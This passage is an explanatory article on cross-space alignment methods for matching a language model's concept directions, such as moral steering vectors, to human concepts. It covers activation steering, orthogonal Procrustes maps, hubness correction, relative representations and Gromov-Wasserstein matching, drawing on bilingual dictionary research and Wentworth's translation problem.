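# Mapping concepts between neural networks and humans with cross-space alignment methods

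## What would it mean to find the human counterpart of a model's concept?

Cross-space alignment methods are mathematical techniques for comparing the internal representations of two systems that learned separately, or for translating between them. Cognitive scientists use them to compare how speakers of different languages organise word meanings, neuroscientists use them to pool recordings from different brains, and machine-learning researchers use them to compare neural networks. The methods are also relevant to AI safety. A language model learns a good deal about honesty, harm and fairness from its training text, but it stores this knowledge as unlabelled numbers. Anyone who wants to inspect the model's values has to work out which human ideas, if any, those numbers correspond to.

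The question of a human counterpart arises whenever a researcher finds something inside a model that shifts its moral judgments. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. A representation space is the space of number vectors in which a system encodes its inputs or concepts. Each list of activations is a point in the model's representation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. A concept direction is a direction in that space that tracks a concept. For example, activations lie further along an honesty direction when honesty is at issue in the text. Researchers commonly find a concept direction by running two sets of texts through the model, one with the concept and one without, and subtracting the average activation of the second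 set from that of the first. This method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises as the idea that activation space encodes high-level concepts linearly.

A direction that tracks a concept may still do nothing in the model, so researchers test it by adding it to the activations while the model runs, a technique known as activation steering. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds directions for the basic moral categories of a psychological theory, the intervention is

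h′ = h + αv,

where h is the activation at the final token in some layer, v is the concept direction and α sets the strength and the sign of the push. The researcher then looks for a change in behaviour. One measure comes from the work on context sensitivity: the model reads a scenario that puts pressure on a moral rule such as "Do not kill", with two possible actions, and the researchers record the probability that it picks the action that breaks the rule. If adding v moves a probability of this kind, the direction has a causal effect on the model's moral judgment.

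A steering vector may not represent the concept it is named after. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out that earlier work credited the effect of a moral steering vector to the framework in its name, without testing a rival framework as a control. Such a vector may be the sum of two directions, one specific to that framework and one that pushes the model towards ethical reasoning of any kind. As a control, the paper proposes building a second vector for the competing framework in exactly the same way, and it reports that the two vectors are interchangeable.

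*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between label and function in 14 models. The researchers computed a "category direction" by taking the average activation for moral sentence openings and subtracting the average for openings about other kinds of norm. When the model had to complete the phrase "is a matter of", one step along this direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points in every model, but it did so for both moral and non-moral openings. When the prompt asked for a judgment instead, the direction's effect was not specific to moral items, and without a cue in the prompt, it lowered the model's evaluation of every kind of item. A category direction derived by a different method did affect moral items specifically, though only slightly. The first test alone would have given good reason to call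 the original direction the model's concept of morality, but the second suggests something closer to a disposition to use moral vocabulary.

So a label is a guess about a counterpart, the concept in one system that plays the same role as a given concept in the other. A concept's role includes which situations activate it, how it relates to neighbouring concepts, and how it affects judgments and choices. The category direction matches the human concept of morality in vocabulary but not in judgment. Mistakes matter most for value concepts, meaning concepts of what is good, right or worth pursuing, because getting one wrong means misjudging what the model would treat as a reason to act.

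### Why the raw numbers cannot be compared

Checking whether two vectors point the same way is not a reliable test of whether they represent the same concept, even when they come from two copies of the same architecture trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Training constrains what a network computes but leaves much of the choice of coordinates to chance. Suppose one layer outputs a vector z and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. If we replace z with Qz, where Q is any rotation, and W with WQ⁻¹, the product is still WQ⁻¹Qz = Wz. The original and modified networks behave identically on every input, although their activations are in different coordinates. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions neuron by neuron, which rules out some of these changes, but the neurons of a hidden layer can always be reordered, along with their weights, without changing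 the output.

A two-dimensional example shows how a direct comparison can fail. Suppose one model stores honesty at (1, 0), fairness at (0.8, 0.6) and cruelty at (−1, 0). A second model stores the same concepts rotated by 90 degrees, at (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). Directions are usually compared by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Within each model, the cosine is 0.8 between honesty and fairness and −1 between honesty and cruelty, so the concepts relate to each other in the same way in both models. Across the models, however, the first model's honesty has a cosine of 0 with both the second model's honesty and its cruelty, and the first model's fairness is closest to the second model's honesty.

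Real pairs of models are rarely this tidy, but the pattern is common. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* cites many studies in which separately trained spaces had similar internal structure but different coordinates. The similarity was strongest in large and wide models. These findings suggest either comparing relations within each space or learning the transformation that maps one space onto the other.

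### What stands for the human side

Matching a model's concept to a person's is harder than matching it to another model's, because nobody can read out a person's representation space. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, traces this worry to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could tell if two people experienced colour differently. Cognitive scientists mostly treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from behaviour.

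Similarity judgments are the classic data for mapping human concepts. Participants rate how alike two items are, and multidimensional scaling, a technique from the 1960s, places the items on a map so that more similar ones lie closer together. The map's axes are as arbitrary as a neural network's, since rotating the map doesn't change the distances. The map captures only relations among the listed items, and comparing every pair takes many judgments, since 100 items make 4,950 pairs. Similarity also depends on the respect in which people compare items. Theft resembles fraud if they are thinking of the victim's loss, and burglary if they are thinking of how the crime is done. Averaging over participants hides such differences between people, although some variants of scaling preserve them.

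Ratings avoid the arbitrary axes by asking people to score each item on named scales, such as how harmful or how unfair an act is. But the researcher chooses the scales, so ratings miss any distinction that people draw but the researcher did not think of. Survey answers come closer to values proper, because they record what people endorse or rank above other things. They are still only what people say, so they can be affected by the wording of the question and the wish to look good, and a person who ranks honesty first on a questionnaire may not act on it. Some researchers use a psychological theory instead of collecting new data. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared a model's value directions with the Schwartz value circle, which places compatible human values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

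Brain recordings are the only source on this list that does not depend on a response the person chooses to give. Functional MRI, the most familiar kind, tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by seconds, and each point in the image combines signals from a very large number of neurons. Brains also differ, so neuroscientists have to align different people's responses in a common space before they can analyse the group, as Muttenthaler and colleagues describe. This alignment can introduce errors into the human data before it is compared with a model.

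Human-written text is by far the easiest source to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. A text embedding is a vector that a program computes for a word or sentence from patterns in large collections of writing. It models how people use language, but it doesn't measure anyone's mind, and it misses whatever people know but don't write down. If the system under study is a language model, it learned from much the same writing, so close agreement between its representations and a text embedding may show only that both programs extracted the same regularities from the same text.

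Most of these sources record human behaviour, while a concept direction lies in the model's activations. A researcher can compare behaviour with behaviour by asking the model for similarity judgments too, and behavioural methods carry over well to new kinds of system. But this comparison only covers the model's answers, which may or may not reflect the direction in the opening case.

### Scoring, mapping and swapping

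"Aligning" two representation spaces can refer to several tasks, none of which is alignment in the AI safety sense of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The first task is to score how similar the two spaces are. In the quarter-turn example, a score based on the cosines within each model would be perfect. This single number can help a researcher decide which of five models organises a set of items most like people do, but it does not show which human concept corresponds to a particular direction.

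Mapping tries to answer that question. The researcher learns a function from vectors in one space to vectors in the other, here a rotation by 90 degrees, then applies it to the mystery direction and looks at what lies near the result. Alignment scores and learned maps can give quite different impressions of the same systems. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a finding that most of the computer vision models in one experiment had low alignment with human similarity judgments as they stood, but a learned linear transformation into the human similarity space could close much of the gap. Much of the human structure could be recovered from those models, even though the distances between their original representations did not reflect it.

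Model stitching is a more demanding test. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained connector, then check whether the combined network still works. This tests whether one network can use the other's representations, which scores and maps cannot establish. Researchers cannot run this test with a person because they cannot pass a model's activations to the later stages of human thinking. Any claim about a human counterpart therefore has to rely on scores, maps and any behavioural tests researchers can devise.

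Muttenthaler and colleagues divide the field a little differently, into measuring alignment, bridging two spaces and increasing alignment. Measuring and bridging correspond to scoring and mapping. Increasing alignment means changing at least one of the systems so that it resembles the other more closely, for instance by training a small network to imitate a large one. This is a way to build a model with more human-like concepts, but it doesn't help much in finding out what concepts an existing model has, because it changes the model being examined.

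The methods also differ in how much information they require beforehand. Many require anchor pairs, each consisting of two vectors, one from each space, that are known in advance to represent the same thing. Anchors are easy to obtain with photographs, because the researcher can show the same photograph to a person and to a network. Most similarity scores also require this kind of pairing, even though they ignore coordinates, because the researcher must specify which item in one system goes with which item in the other. Other methods start with no pairs and try to recover the matches from the shape of each space. Muttenthaler and colleagues credit an early one to Goldstone and Rogosky, who in 2002 extracted plausible matches between two concept systems at the same time as the overall mapping.

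Choosing anchors is awkward for value concepts. Pairing a model's "fairness" direction with people's ratings of the word "fairness" assumes the correspondence under investigation. Concrete cases are safer anchors, because a researcher can give the same story about a broken promise to both the model and the participants without assuming anything about how either interprets it. The method then has to infer the concept from the cases.

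### Wentworth's translation problem

In November 2020 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment theory, posed a more general version of the problem. He asked how to take a utility function over one model's latent variables and find the equivalent function over another model's. A latent variable is a quantity that a model of the world infers without observing it directly, and a utility function assigns each state of affairs a number that represents how desirable it is.

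*The Pointers Problem*, another of his essays, explains why he defines utility functions over latent variables. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy. A person infers others' happiness from their faces and words, so happiness is a latent variable in that person's own model of the world, and another mind's model may not include it. For an AI system to pursue what people value, or for people to check whether it does, something has to connect people's latent variables to the system's.

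Let a person's values be u(H), where H stands for the latent variables in the person's model, and let A stand for those in the AI system's model. If a translation T turns any setting of A into the matching setting of H, the equivalent utility function is u(T(A)). All the difficulty is in finding T. The opening case starts from the AI's side of the same problem, since the researcher has a piece of A, the concept direction, and wants to know what it corresponds to in H. Wentworth acknowledged that he did not yet know what criteria a good correspondence should satisfy, so "equivalent" was partly a placeholder.

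He separated an easy version from a hard one. In the easy version, both models have the same inputs and outputs, and the task is to find latent variables that behave alike in both. *Translating between Latent Spaces*, a forum post, sketches how this could work for two models of the same small world, one that represents objects and one that represents only local states. The first model generates sequences of observations, and the second infers its own latent state from each sequence. The researcher labels each latent state with the object concept that the first model was using. A decision tree or a small neural network then learns to predict the label from the latent state, and the trained predictor is the translation. The post argues that the translation becomes perfect in the limit where the two models can be compared on every possible input. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025)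 gives conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents who make the same predictions.

In the hard version of the problem, the two systems do not share inputs and outputs. They may learn from different kinds of data, such as infrared and visible light, or one may observe directly what the other can only infer. Because they cannot be compared on the same observations, someone has to work out where one system's inputs and outputs appear in the other's model of the world, or locate both systems' inputs and outputs in a third model that includes the two.

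The case of a person and a language model falls somewhere between the two versions of the problem. They share a channel, since both can read the same sentence, and experiments that show identical text to models and participants in effect treat the problem as the easy version. But people also learn what cruelty is by seeing it and suffering it, and a comparison confined to text may miss whatever part of the concept they learned that way. Wentworth was somewhat encouraged that people pass concepts to one another without first agreeing on a detailed model of the physical world, which suggests that translation should not require one. In 2020 he knew of no work that showed how to translate concepts without such a model.

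## How is a map between two spaces learned from known pairs?

The basic method came from research on machine translation. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) used word embeddings, which give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. They trained one set on English text and another, separately, on Spanish text. They then plotted the vectors for the numbers one to five in each language and rotated the plots by hand. The two arrangements looked much alike, as did those for a handful of animals.

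This suggested that a simple linear map might carry one language onto the other. Mikolov and his co-authors took the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language, got their translations from Google Translate, and looked for the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ is the vector of the i-th source word and zᵢ the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and picked the target word with the highest cosine to the result. They tested the map on the next 1,000 words by frequency. From English to Spanish, the first guess agreed with Google Translate 33% of the time, against 13% for a method that compared spellings. From English to Czech the figures were 27% and 5%. The Czech result is the more telling one, because spelling gives so little help there that the map must have relied on the arrangement of the vectors. Both scores are also on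 the low side, since the test counted synonyms as errors.

### Why rotations and reflections?

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, noticed that this procedure fits W by straight-line distance but looks up translations by cosine, which ignores length. They therefore scaled every word vector to length 1 and required W to be orthogonal (WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix), so that it could only rotate and reflect the vectors. With 300-dimensional vectors for English and Spanish, the share of correct first guesses rose from 30.4% to 39.0%.

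Because Xing and colleagues made both changes together, their result does not show how much the restriction on W contributed. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (Smith, Turban and colleagues, 2017) gives a closer comparison of orthogonal and unrestricted maps, using the same English and Italian embeddings, dictionary and lookup rule for both. The orthogonal map scored 36.9% from English to Italian, against 33.8% for the unrestricted map, and 32.2% against 24.9% from Italian to English.

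An orthogonal map leaves every distance as it was. If x and x′ are two row vectors, then

‖xW − x′W‖² = (x − x′)WWᵀ(x − x′)ᵀ = ‖x − x′‖²,

because WWᵀ = I. Angles survive for the same reason. If honesty and fairness have a cosine of 0.8 inside a model, they still have a cosine of 0.8 after the map has moved them into the human space. This matters to someone inspecting a model, because the map cannot manufacture a resemblance by pulling some concepts together and pushing others apart.

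The restriction also protects against bad anchor pairs. Smith and colleagues replaced their dictionary with pairs of identical strings, using the 47,074 that occur in both the English and the Italian vocabulary, such as "London" and "DNA". Many of these pairs are useless because words with the same spelling can have different meanings. The unrestricted map fell to 1%, while their own procedure reached 40%. Their procedure included two improvements besides the orthogonal map, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the restriction. But canonical correlation analysis, an older technique that rescales both spaces and then rotates them, reached 29% without either improvement, so most of the gap probably comes from the kind of map.

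Smith and colleagues also offer a proof that the map "should" be orthogonal. They argue that if W maps a word into the other language, Wᵀ should map it back to where it began, which requires WWᵀ = I. This is a reasonable requirement for a translation, but it doesn't establish that any two real spaces are related by a rotation. A rotation can align two spaces exactly only if they are isomorphic, meaning that their items stand in the same relations to one another. *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (2019) notes that some pairs of languages are not isomorphic, and that orthogonal maps between them fail.

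### The orthogonal Procrustes solution

Finding the best orthogonal map is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution, which Peter Schönemann published in 1966. Put the model's anchors in the rows of a matrix X and their human partners in the same rows of a matrix Y. The task is to minimise ‖XW − Y‖² over all orthogonal W, where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Expanding the square gives

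‖XW − Y‖² = ‖XW‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. W preserves lengths, so ‖XW‖ equals ‖X‖, and the first two terms do not depend on W at all. Only the trace is left to maximise.

The next step is the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. Let XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on, none of them negative. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace unchanged, so

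tr(WᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ΣVᵀWᵀU) = Σᵢ σᵢZᵢᵢ, with Z = VᵀWᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when every Zᵢᵢ is 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving VᵀWᵀU = I gives

W = UVᵀ.

This answer omits the stretch Σ and keeps the two rotations. Smith and colleagues computed it directly, whereas Xing and colleagues had only approximated it by alternating small adjustments to W with a step that made W orthogonal again.

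The quarter-turn example can now be solved. Suppose that a language model and a group of people have both read two short stories, one about a returned wallet and one about a shared meal. The model stores them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), while the people's ratings place them at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then

X = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], Y = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], XᵀY = [[0, −1], [1, 0]].

XᵀY is already orthogonal, so its stretch Σ is the identity matrix and W = UVᵀ = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], a quarter turn clockwise. Multiplying the anchors by W confirms that each lands on its partner. The researcher then takes a concept that played no part in the fitting, which the model stores at (−0.6, 0.8). Its image is

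(−0.6, 0.8)W = (0.8, 0.6).

The same calculation works for a concept direction, which is a difference between two average activations, because a linear map sends the difference of two points to the difference of their images.

An orthogonal W requires both spaces to have the same number of dimensions, but a model's activations may have thousands and a set of human ratings may have ten. Xing and colleagues padded the shorter vectors with a small constant and rescaled them, which they called ad hoc. A researcher can also compress the larger space first, but this risks discarding the dimensions that carry the concept.

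### From a mapped point to a named concept

The researcher names the counterpart by comparing the mapped point with a list of human concepts whose positions are known. If people place fairness at (0.8, 0.6), honesty at (1, 0) and cruelty at (−1, 0), the cosines with the mapped point are 1, 0.8 and −0.8, so the researcher chooses fairness, which has the highest cosine.

The usual score for such lookups is precision at 1, the share of test items whose nearest neighbour is a correct counterpart. Precision at 5 counts a success if any of the five nearest neighbours is correct. How impressive a score is depends heavily on the number of candidates. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) searched among 200,000 target words, so a random guess would almost never be right. With a list of 20 human values, a random guess would be right 5% of the time, and a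 precision at 1 of 30% would be much less impressive than in translation.

A nearest-neighbour lookup always returns a match, even for a concept that has no counterpart. Mikolov and colleagues found that the cosine of the best match roughly measures confidence. With larger training texts, their English-to-Spanish map had a precision at 1 of 53%. Accepting only matches with a cosine of at least 0.6 raised precision to 71% but cut the share of words covered from 92.5% to 54%. A similar cutoff would let a researcher report that a model's concept has no near match among the human concepts on the list, but it would have to be set separately for each pair of spaces.

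Hubness is a subtler source of error. In spaces with many dimensions, some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points, while some points are near neighbours of none. A hub on the candidate list gets chosen in cases where one of its neighbours is the correct match. A general word such as "good" might do this among value concepts, since it has something in common with nearly all of them.

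Conneau and colleagues correct for hubs with cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. For a mapped source vector xW and a candidate y, the adjusted score is

CSLS(xW, y) = 2 cos(xW, y) − r_T(xW) − r_S(y).

Here r_T(xW) is the average cosine between the mapped vector and its K nearest candidates, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between the candidate and its K nearest mapped source vectors. A hub has a high r_S, so its score is reduced more than those of other candidates. Suppose a mapped concept has a cosine of 0.70 with goodness and 0.65 with fairness. Suppose also that r_T is 0.50, and r_S is 0.65 for goodness and 0.40 for fairness. The plain lookup returns goodness. Under CSLS, goodness scores 1.40 − 0.50 − 0.65 = 0.25 and fairness scores 1.30 − 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.40, so CSLS returns fairness.

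With an orthogonal map fitted on 5,000 source words, CSLS raised precision at 1 from 77.4% to 81.4% for English to Spanish, and from 22.1% to 29.3% for English to Esperanto. The results hardly changed when K, the number of nearest neighbours used in the averages, was 5, 10 or 50. However, the correction needs a good number of items on both sides. An average over ten neighbours means little when the list has only about fifteen entries, as is often the case in studies of values.

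### How many pairs, and how flexible a map?

The minimum number of anchors depends on how many free parameters the map has. An unrestricted linear map between two d-dimensional spaces has d² free parameters, and each pair supplies d equations, so fixing the map takes at least d independent pairs. An orthogonal map has only d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, and d − 1 independent pairs fix it except for one possible reflection. In the two-dimensional example, the wallet story alone would leave the held-out concept at either (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6), and the second story is needed to decide between them.

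With fewer anchors than that, Procrustes still returns a matrix, but the anchors determine it only for the directions they span, and the rest is arbitrary. For example, 100 anchors span at most 100 of a model's 4,000 dimensions, which leaves the map arbitrary on most of the space. The researcher should check how much of the concept direction lies within the anchors' span before trusting where the map sends it.

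Real data are noisy, so experiments need more pairs than the count suggests. According to *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models* (Li, Korhonen and Vulić, 2023), translation researchers usually call a map supervised when it is learned from 5,000 or more pairs. Li and colleagues ran VecMap, a standard mapping program, on 20 language directions. Its average precision at 1 was 51.0% with 5,000 pairs and 46.7% with 1,000. The drop is small partly because VecMap can add its own pairs as it runs.

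Denisová and Rychlý (2025), in *Evaluating Bilingual Lexicon Induction without Lexical Data*, measured how well mapping can do under ideal conditions. They trained two sets of embeddings on the same Czech Wikipedia text from different random starting weights, and disguised the words in one set so that the mapping programs could not match them by spelling. With 5,000 known pairs and vectors of at least 100 dimensions, two of the three programs matched every test word correctly, to the precision reported. With only 20 or 50 dimensions, accuracy dropped sharply when there were fewer than 100 pairs.

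When two spaces differ only by chance, learning the map is close to a solved problem, so errors in translation must come mostly from real differences between the spaces or from flaws in the dictionaries. Conneau and colleagues have evidence that real differences matter. Their precision in translating words from English to Italian was 44.9% with embeddings from one collection of web text and 63.7% with embeddings from Wikipedia. They attributed most of the gain to the change of text, and suggested that words appear in more similar contexts across the two Wikipedias. A model and a person learn from material that differs far more than the two Wikipedias do, which gives some reason to expect lower scores when mapping between them.

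When two spaces differ, an unrestricted linear map can stretch one dimension and shrink another, which may help when comparing models with people. Suppose a model encodes both harm and unfairness, but harm dominates its distances, while people weigh the two equally. Stretching the model's unfairness dimension can then align the spaces, which no rotation can do.

With d independent anchors or fewer, an unrestricted linear map can match any set of targets exactly, even if the targets are wrong. Suppose someone mistakenly pairs the story about the meal with fairness, at (0.8, 0.6). An unrestricted map will fit both anchors exactly by reducing the right angle between the two stories to about 37 degrees. An orthogonal map preserves angles, so it cannot fit both anchors, and the researcher can tell from the leftover error that something is wrong.

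Nonlinear maps increase both the gain and the risk. *TokAlign++* (2026) lists several that researchers have tried for translation, including some built from autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that their linear map did as well as neural network classifiers. When used to inspect a model's values, a nonlinear map can also compute a human distinction that the model itself never makes. The match then reflects what the map learned from the anchors. The map also may not send a direction v in one space to a single direction in the other, because the effect of a step along v can depend on where the step starts.

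### Keeping anchors apart from test items

A perfect fit on the anchors is weak evidence that a map will work on other pairs, so researchers test it on separate pairs. MUSE, the standard benchmark for bilingual dictionaries, covers 110 language pairs and splits each dictionary into a training part and a test part, as *Comparable Corpora* (2025) describes.

Even so, information can leak across the split between training and test pairs. Denisová and Rychlý cite an analysis that found that the same word often appears in both parts of a MUSE dictionary in different inflected forms. For example, "run" might be an anchor and "running" a test item. Another study they cite found that over 30% of the pairs in many of the dictionaries are identical strings, such as names and brands. High scores on such items are weak evidence that the map matches words by meaning.

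Leakage happens easily with value concepts. If one anchor is a story in which Anna breaks a promise to Ben, a second story in which Ben breaks a promise to Anna is hardly a new test. A stricter design leaves out every story about promises when fitting the map, then tests whether the map still puts those stories in the right place. The researcher also has to choose any cutoff or number of dimensions without looking at the test items, because picking the setting that scores best on them is another way of fitting to them.

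### Comparing without a fitted map

A different approach uses anchor pairs but fits no matrix. Moschella and colleagues introduced it in 2023 under the name of relative representations, and *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) is one of several later papers that build on it. An item's relative representation is the list of its similarities to K anchors:

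r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), sim(x, a₂), …, sim(x, a_K)).

Each system computes this list with its own copies of the anchors, in the same order. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) calls these matched sets parallel anchors. It measures similarity by cosine because rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale don't change it. In the example, the model's held-out concept (−0.6, 0.8) has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the model's two anchors. Human fairness at (0.8, 0.6) has the same cosines with the human anchors, so the two concepts can be matched without finding the quarter turn.

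Relative representations suit human data fairly well because they require only similarities, which people can judge directly, whereas a Procrustes map requires coordinates for the human concepts. Comparing 100 concepts with 20 anchors takes 2,000 judgments, less than half the number needed to compare every pair. People's ratings are not cosines, though, so the researcher would first have to convert the two to a common scale.

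It shares some weaknesses with the fitted map. Stretching a space along one dimension changes the cosines, so the lists diverge when the spaces are not isomorphic. With too few anchors, two different concepts can get the same list. A wrong anchor pair distorts one entry in every list, whereas a Procrustes map spreads the error over all the anchors. Later work has therefore focused on improving the anchors. *ReLATE* (2026) describes methods that average groups of similar items into a single anchor or expand a small set of pairs into a large one, and its own method learns the anchors as free vectors from paired images and text.

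### Bilingual dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Prompting a language model now competes with fitted maps at word translation. Li and colleagues gave models a word to translate, along with five known pairs whose source words were close to it in an embedding space. For the Croatian word for "lizard", the five examples were all names of animals. A 13-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, averaged 60.2% across 20 translation directions, compared with 51.0% for VecMap. On a set of lower-resource languages, the best mapping method still scored higher.

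*Few-shot Prompting or Supervised Tuning?* (Naorem, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using language models on distant language pairs. Prompts with five examples did better than training the model on a dictionary in about 83% of cases, but worked poorly from English into some languages with many word forms. Older techniques are still used where text is scarce. *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (Litschko, Plank and Frassinelli, 2026) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, using only similarities in spelling and sound. The forests scored 0.585 on Bavarian, against 0.555 for a 123-billion-parameter language model, on a measure that combines the accuracy of the proposed pairs with the share of true pairs found.

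Neither prompting nor spelling is much help with a concept direction. Prompting works for languages because one model has learned both and the question can be put in words, while a direction is a list of numbers with no agreed name. In this recent work, *TokAlign++* addresses the problem most similar to finding counterparts for directions. It treats the token vectors of two vocabularies as if they were two languages and matches them using dictionary induction.

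*Self-Augmented In-Context Learning for Unsupervised Word Translation* (2024) reports that fitted maps also outperformed language models when there were no known pairs to put in the prompt, especially on lower-resource languages. The paper's remedy was to have the model propose translations, then use the ones it was most confident of as examples in the prompt.

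## Can a map be found with no known pairs?

Procrustes maps and relative representations both depend on anchor pairs, but nobody knows the pairs in advance for an unfamiliar concept inside a model. Suppose a researcher has found thirty directions that shift a model's moral judgments, none with an obvious label, and also has a survey in which people judged how similar thirty human values are to one another. Matching directions to values by hand would assume the answer the researcher is looking for. Stories given to both the model and the people could serve as anchors, but a survey that someone else ran years ago will not include them. Unsupervised methods estimate the pairs from how the items within each space relate to one another.

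### Matching items by their distances

Suppose a model has three unlabelled concepts, p, q and r. The distance is 3 from p to q, 4 from q to r, and 5 from p to r. People's similarity judgments put honesty and loyalty 3 apart, honesty and fairness 4 apart, and loyalty and fairness 5 apart. The longest distances should correspond, so p and r are loyalty and fairness in some order, and q is honesty. Since p is 3 from q, and loyalty is 3 from honesty, p must be loyalty and r must be fairness. This method needs no known pairs or coordinates, but all three distances must differ. If two were equal, two matchings would fit equally well.

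Real distances never agree exactly, so the methods look for the matching with the least total disagreement. Let D be the model's dissimilarity matrix, a table of the distances between every two items within one system, and let E be the human one. A matching π gives each model item i a human partner π(i), and the aim is to minimise

Σᵢⱼ (D[i, j] − E[π(i), π(j)])².

If we count each pair of items once, the correct matching in the example has a disagreement of 0, and the other five have 2, 2, 6, 6 and 8.

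Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. The score depends on two matches at a time, so we can't judge whether p is loyalty without also deciding what q and r are. A computer can check all 3,628,800 possible matchings of ten items, but twenty items have more than two billion billion. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Practical methods therefore start from a guess and improve it, but they often stop at a local minimum, a matching that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Suppose a method has matched the network's five care concepts with five human honour concepts, and its five honour concepts with five human care concepts. Moving one care concept to its proper place would separate it from the other four and raise the total disagreement. A method that accepts only improvements will not correct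 the error, because the two groups have to be swapped together.

### Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport

Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, or GWOT, makes the search easier by allowing partial matches. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving weight from one set of points to another as cheaply as possible. With n items on each side, every item starts with a weight of 1/n, and a transport plan Γ is a table whose entry Γᵢⱼ gives the amount that moves from model item i to human item j. Ordinary optimal transport needs a cost for each such move, usually the distance from i to j, and two spaces without shared coordinates have no such distance. GWOT uses only the distances within each space. It minimises

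Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢₖ − Eⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ − λH(Γ).

If the plan matches i to j and k to l, the first term adds a penalty for the difference between the i–k distance and the j–l distance. H is the entropy of the plan, which is highest when the plan spreads its weight evenly, and λ sets the size of the reward for spreading. A large λ makes the problem smoother and quicker to solve but blurs the matches, while a small λ gives nearly one-to-one matches but a harder problem with more local minima.

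Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) applied GWOT to translation in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*. Their algorithm gives every possible match a penalty based on how badly it fits the rest of the current plan. It then solves an ordinary transport problem with those penalties, using the Sinkhorn algorithm, which converts them to positive weights and rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn until both have the right totals. The algorithm repeats both steps until the plan settles. The final plan is a probabilistic dictionary in which Γᵢⱼ indicates how likely word j is to be the translation of word i. Memory limited the method to 20,000 words, so for larger vocabularies they fitted a Procrustes map to the matches in the plan.

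The choice of λ mattered most for distant languages. Raising λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ lowered precision at 1 from 81.7% to 78.3% for English to Spanish, and from 45.1% to 26.1% for English to Russian. Like relative representations, GWOT suits human similarity judgments, and cognitive scientists now use it to compare people with models.

### Wasserstein Procrustes

Another approach searches for the matching and the rotation together. Let the rows of X be the model's items and the rows of Y the human ones, in unknown order. A permutation matrix P reorders the rows of Y, and the problem is to minimise

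‖XQ − PY‖²

over every orthogonal Q and every permutation P. Each half is easy if the other is known. With P fixed, this is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and the solution is UVᵀ as before. With Q fixed, the points already share a space, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching exactly. Wasserstein Procrustes alternates between the two.

Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018) report in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* that plain alternation quickly gets stuck, even on small problems. They used the link with quadratic assignment to find a better starting point. For a given P, the best rotation makes the trace in the Procrustes derivation equal to the sum of the singular values of XᵀPY. If we maximise the sum of their squares instead, Q drops out, leaving a quadratic assignment problem on the similarity tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ. They then allowed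 fractional matches, which makes this problem convex, so it has no false minima. Its solution gives a soft matching, which is then used to find a first rotation.

They tested the idea on pairs of English embeddings, for which the true matching is known. When the two sets differed only in their random seed, accuracy was 70% from a random start and 100% from the convex solution. When the sets came from different training algorithms, accuracy was 59% and 98.5%, respectively. The convex solution alone had an accuracy of 0.00 in the test with different algorithms, so a starting point can lead to a mostly correct matching even when its own word matches are useless.

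### Rough guesses and refinement

MUSE, the program Conneau and colleagues released with the dictionaries of the same name, gets its first guess at the map from adversarial training. A small neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish mapped source vectors from real target vectors. Meanwhile, training adjusts the map W, keeping it close to orthogonal, so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Each cloud of word vectors has dense and sparse regions, and the two clouds are hardest to tell apart when W aligns matching regions.

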